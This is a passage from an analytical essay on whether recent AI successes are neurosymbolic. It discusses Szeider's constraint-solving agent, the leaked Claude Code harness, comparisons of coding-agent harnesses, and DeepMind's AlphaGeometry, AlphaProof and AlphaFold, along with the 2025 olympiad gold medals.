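Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, has tested a more general combination. In constraint programming, the user describes a problem as a set of variables and the conditions they must meet, and a solver searches for values that satisfy them all. In a 2026 tutorial, *Neurosymbolic AI: Solvers and LLMs*, he reports results on 101 such problems stated in plain language. The best workflow with steps fixed in advance solved about 70%. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could write and run Python as many times as needed, solved all of them.

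Szeider attributes the improvement to feedback from running the code. In one puzzle, letters stood for digits and the numbers were twenty digits long, too large for the solver to store. After getting an error, the agent rewrote the problem column by column, with carried digits, as in addition on paper. The solver could not have produced this reformulation, and without running the code, the model might not have detected that its first version failed.

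The gain may be smaller than 30 points. Szeider first clarified 31 ambiguous problem descriptions and corrected 19 reference solutions, and he does not specify whether the 70% figure came from running the same model on the corrected problems. The perfect score is still strong evidence that a network and a solver work well together on this kind of task.

Szeider also found that an 800-line prompt with detailed guidance did no better than one of fewer than 50 lines. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, even though the agent relies on a symbolic solver.

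Another of Szeider's experiments bears on Belle and Marcus's argument that logical reasoning should survive a change of names. He asked language models to suggest extra constraints that would speed up a solver on a known puzzle about scheduling golfers. The suggestions were as good or better when he turned the golfers into zoo animals, but worse when he replaced the meaningful names with abstract symbols. The models were doing more than recalling a familiar puzzle, but unlike a solver, they relied on the meaning of the words.

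### Claude Code and its harness

Marcus made a bolder claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in April 2026, he wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He based this on leaked code. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, Nolan (2026) reported for *Fortune* that Anthropic had accidentally published about 500,000 lines of the harness, though not the model's weights.

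Marcus pointed to `print.ts`, a file he described as a 3,167-line "kernel" with 486 branch points, much of it if-then rules. He thought the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it at once. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* presents a function of the same length as an example of bad engineering, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic code "a mess".

Liu, Zhao and colleagues examined the source code in *Dive into Claude Code* (2026) and placed the core of the system in another file, `query.ts`. The core is a simple loop of tool calls in which the model decides what to do. Most of the remaining code manages permissions, memory, extensions and the limited amount of text the model can read at once. Liu and colleagues contrast this with systems such as LangGraph, in which developers specify the order of decisions in advance. They think Claude Code's design rests on the premise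 that increasingly capable models gain more from a rich working environment than from constraints on their choices.

The harness is symbolic, and some of its benefits do not depend on the quality of the network. If a rule forbids an action, the harness blocks it even when someone has manipulated the model into requesting it. But this differs from the role Marcus's argument suggests, because the rules mostly govern what the model may do and leave the reasoning to the model. A network, working through its tools, also wrote some of the symbolic code. According to Tech Trenches, Claude Code's lead engineer, Boris Cherny, said in December 2025 that Claude Code had written all of his contributions to its code over the previous thirty days.

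To find out what makes Claude Code better, one can keep the model fixed and change the harness. The results disagree:

- In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), an AI evaluation organisation compared the two companies' products with its own default harnesses, one of them a very simple loop. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that each combination could handle. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 appeared to do better than METR's harnesses.
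- *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses running the same model, and only the largest was clearly more than chance. The amount of text the model processed per solved task differed by up to 40 times.
- Vaughan (2026), in *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench*, a post on a personal blog, lists much larger gaps on a set of command-line tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 74.7% in a harness called Terminus-KIRA and 81.8% in another called ForgeCode.
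- Vaughan (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, gives the figures most favourable to Marcus. On CORE-Bench, Opus scored 42% with a minimal harness and 78% in Claude Code.

Vaughan's figures are second-hand and do not fit together well. Opus in Claude Code scores 58.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one post and 77% in the other. The second post also reports that a special configuration raised the 77% to 92.1%. That configuration was a file of written guidance for the model, so the extra 15 points came from better instructions in ordinary language. A change to the harness can therefore raise scores substantially without adding symbolic code.

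METR's result is the most direct evidence against Marcus's explanation, since a simple loop did about as well as Anthropic's elaborate product. But METR's harnesses also let the model act through tools, so the result is not evidence that a network does as well alone. Without some harness, a model could not open a file or run a test. All these comparisons are between hybrids, so they can show which works better but not how much of the ability comes from being a hybrid.

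Szeider also kept the harness fixed, with the same interpreter and short prompt, and changed the model. On ten of his constraint problems, with three runs each, the agent succeeded every time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 87% of the time with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and 80 to 83% of the time with DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok. The differences therefore came from the networks.

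## What is symbolic in AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and AlphaFold

Marcus's fourth premise rests on specialised systems from Google DeepMind. Their public designs show what each symbolic part does. In geometry, researchers have also run the neural and symbolic parts separately, which shows how each performs without the other.

### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry proves theorems in plane geometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe it as a loop between a deduction engine, which is ordinary software, and a small language model. Suppose it has to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C:

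1. The engine applies its rules to the given facts until it can derive nothing new. It does not reach the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and proposes an extra point, D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with D in the diagram. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and the shared side AD), so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

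Harder problems go round the loop several times. The model only suggests points, and the engine supplies every deduction.

The engine combines geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one" with algebra. It writes facts about angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and solves them by elimination. For example, given *a* − *b* = *b* − *c*, *d* − *c* = *a* − *d* and *b* − *c* = *c* − *e*, it derives *b* = *d*.

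The engine also produced all the model's training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and had the engine derive whatever followed. A program then traced each conclusion back through its derivation to find the facts it depended on. Some proofs used points that the conclusion did not mention. One proof that HA is perpendicular to BC, for instance, used two other points, D and E. The program relabelled such points as constructions that a solver would have to think of, and the model learned to supply them. This gave 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed extra points. Marcus suspects that training networks on data generated by symbolic rules is common, and this is a clear case of it.

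Trinh and colleagues tested the parts on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students:

| System | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Rules and algebra (the full engine) | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-designed heuristics for adding points | 18 |
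| AlphaGeometry, its model trained only on proofs with extra points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone solved almost half the problems, and adding the language model solved eleven more. Using GPT-4 instead added only one, so the specialised training mattered. The language model also did better when its training included proofs that needed no extra points. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this is because a construction's usefulness depends on what the engine can deduce from it.

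Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, improved both the symbolic engine, which ran more than 300 times faster, and the language model, which was now based on Google's Gemini. On 50 problems covering all the olympiad geometry from 2000 to 2024, the engine alone solved 16 and the full system solved 42. The model still needed many guesses. On the 26 problems that required extra points, the system solved two when the model made only its most likely suggestion, and nine when it could try 32.

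Chervonyi and colleagues also removed the engine and asked the model to write whole proofs. Most of the model's steps were valid, but it produced no complete proofs. They see this as a sign that language models might eventually manage without symbolic tools, but they expect the tools to remain essential until models are faster and stop hallucinating.

The link between the two halves of the original AlphaGeometry is quite simple, since Trinh and colleagues describe the model and the engine as taking turns. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Brandon Colelough credits AlphaGeometry with a more sophisticated integration than turn-taking. His description fits AlphaGeometry 2 better, because its model receives what the engine has already derived before it suggests a point.

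### Geometry without a neural network

These tests show what AlphaGeometry loses without its network, but they leave open whether something simpler could take the network's place.

Wu's method is an algebraic procedure from the 1970s that gives every point coordinates, turns the problem into polynomial equations and works out whether the conclusion follows from them. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved fifteen with it, all but one within five seconds on a laptop. When they ran it alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine and accepted a proof from either, they solved 21 without a neural network, four fewer than the full AlphaGeometry system. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had not, so AlphaGeometry and Wu's method together solved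 27.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, kept the loop but removed the language model. When their engine got stuck, the program added a few random points and tried again, thousands of times if necessary. It solved 25 problems this way, and 28 when it favoured promising points, such as those where at least three lines or circles meet.

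They also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs. One step assumes that three points lie on a line, which the proof never establishes, so they count AlphaGeometry's score as 24. The error is in a deduction, which the symbolic engine performs. Explicit rules are easier to inspect than a network's weights, but people can still make mistakes when writing or programming them.

The systems in this comparison differ in more than whether they use a network or random guesses. Duan and colleagues' engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for the same point, which helps with some hard proofs. On a new set of 409 problems, their best method solved 70%, random points 53% and AlphaGeometry 43%, but AlphaGeometry had to run with a much narrower search than in its original tests. A good network may also matter more as problems get harder. AlphaGeometry 2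 solved all 30 of the older problems, while the heuristic program solved only two of the 22 hardest in the new set.

Even so, a fast symbolic engine and many guesses can reproduce most of what the neural network contributed in 2024. AlphaGeometry is therefore strong evidence that symbolic methods are useful, but weaker evidence that a hybrid is necessary. Its success is also narrow, because the original system's language could express only 75% of olympiad geometry problems and its rules are of no use in number theory.

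### AlphaProof

AlphaProof works on a wider range of mathematics because its symbolic part is Lean, a general proof assistant. In Lean, a user builds a proof by applying tactics, short commands that change what remains to be proved. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) turned this process into something like a one-player game in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

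Suppose the task is to show that for every number *n* there is a larger prime. The network might propose letting *p* be the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1. Lean executes the tactic and returns the new position, where it remains to show that *p* is larger than *n*. If a tactic is invalid, Lean rejects it. The network also estimates how many steps are left, and a search program uses the estimates to decide which approaches to pursue. When a goal splits into several parts, the search rates it as hard as its hardest part, because the proof needs all of them.

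Lean also provides the feedback for training. The network first learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. It then attempted some 80 million formal problems, which a Gemini model had translated from about a million in ordinary language. A mistranslated problem was still useful, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic it used, which favoured short proofs. Only proofs and disproofs that Lean had verified changed the network's weights.

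Lean therefore has a different role from AlphaGeometry's engine, which solves half the problems alone. Lean has some automatic tactics for routine steps, but it mostly checks ideas that come from elsewhere. It also provides the positions the network searches and a reward that a plausible but wrong argument cannot earn. Hubert and colleagues do not test a version of AlphaProof without Lean.

AlphaProof solved more problems when it had more computing power while Lean stayed the same. With two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, it solved 33% of past olympiad problems outside geometry. With twelve hours, it solved 44%. It solved 58% when it could also train on variants of each problem, using the equivalent of 500 chip-days per problem. The broad scaling view predicts this pattern, and the pattern depends on a symbolic checker at every step.

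At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days, whereas contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, welcomed AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as hybrids. But he called it "a kind of cheat" that people had translated the problems into formal language. The objection was fair, though this step was already close to being automated. In a side experiment, Hubert and colleagues' automatic translator correctly formalised the three problems that AlphaProof solved.

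### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, is the hardest of the three to call neurosymbolic. In the 2021 version, conventional software first searches databases for related proteins in other organisms. If two positions in the sequence tend to mutate together, they are probably close together in the folded protein. A neural network uses these clues to fill in a table of relationships between pairs of amino acids, and then predicts where the atoms go. A physics program can then make small corrections to the predicted structure.

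The designers built a good deal of knowledge into the network. The distances between any three points constrain one another:

d(*i*, *j*) ≤ d(*i*, *k*) + d(*k*, *j*)

AlphaFold's "triangle updates" use the network's information about the pairs *i*, *k* and *k*, *j* to update its estimate for *i*, *j*. Another component ensures that rotating the whole protein does not change the prediction.

But the design only makes relationships like the inequality easier to learn. The network predicts from trained weights and does not apply the inequality as a rule. d'Avila Garcez's definition requires a system to manipulate symbols, so only the database search and the optional physics program might qualify. If knowledge built into a network's layout were enough, an ordinary image classifier would count too, because its design builds in the assumption that a cat looks much the same anywhere in the picture.

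AlphaFold 3 (2024) removed some of this structure but kept the triangle updates. It relies less on related proteins and starts from random atom positions, which it refines step by step. It has no built-in treatment of rotation and instead learned from randomly rotated examples. As a result of this simplification, it sometimes produces overlapping atoms or the mirror image of the correct molecule. It also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules.

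Apple's SimpleFold (2025) dropped those as well, along with the search for related proteins, and used general-purpose layers like those in language models. It came close to the 2021 AlphaFold on standard tests. But most of its millions of training structures were predictions by earlier models, including AlphaFold. SimpleFold shows that a general network can predict protein structures without most of the specialised parts, but not that it could have learned to do so without training data from systems that had them.

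### Gold medals in ordinary language

In his 2024 essay, Marcus wrote that language models were "constitutionally incapable of checking their own work" and had to become components of larger systems. That claim faced a severe test in July 2025, days after he published his essay on o3 and Grok 4. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

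Olympiad officials graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired its own judges. The contest's president, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, described Google's answers as clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Willison thought Google's result was much more impressive than the 2024 silver because a single model achieved it within the time limit, without anyone translating the problems.

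According to The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols*, both models reportedly solved the problems without symbolic tools, though verifiers may have been used in their training. The DeepMind researcher Andrew Lampinen drew the opposite lesson to Marcus's, arguing that formal systems such as Lean are tools that people learn to use, and that putting an exact symbolic solver at the centre, with a neural network assisting it, reverses how intelligence works.

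Marcus responded with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Davis and Marcus, 2025). They called the results "awfully impressive" but stressed how little the companies had disclosed. Google said it had used new reinforcement learning techniques with theorem-proving data and had given the model a collection of good solutions and some hints. OpenAI said its system was a language model that predicts the next token, with nothing in its design specific to mathematics. Davis and Marcus doubted that OpenAI's system was a standard language model, because its proofs read like someone muttering through an informal talk. They asked whether the two companies' systems were compatible with tools such as code, but did not claim that either system was neurosymbolic.

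Davis and Marcus describe how two models solved a geometry problem. Google's model gave a traditional proof in the style of Euclid. OpenAI's turned the diagram into algebraic constraints and worked through more than 300 lines of manipulation. This resembles the strategy behind Wu's method, except that the model reportedly did the algebra in its own text. Davis and Marcus treat the proof's length as a weakness, which it is as exposition. But the proof also bears directly on the dispute, because the model apparently did a long symbolic manipulation correctly without a separate program.

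That could count in favour of symbols by the criterion Marcus set out in 2020, if researchers found variables and operations inside the network. It is much harder to reconcile with Belle and Marcus's 2026 claim that a solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". If the reports about tools are right, olympiad-level proof does not require such a solver while the model is working on the problem. A checker may still have been important in training, as it was for AlphaProof.
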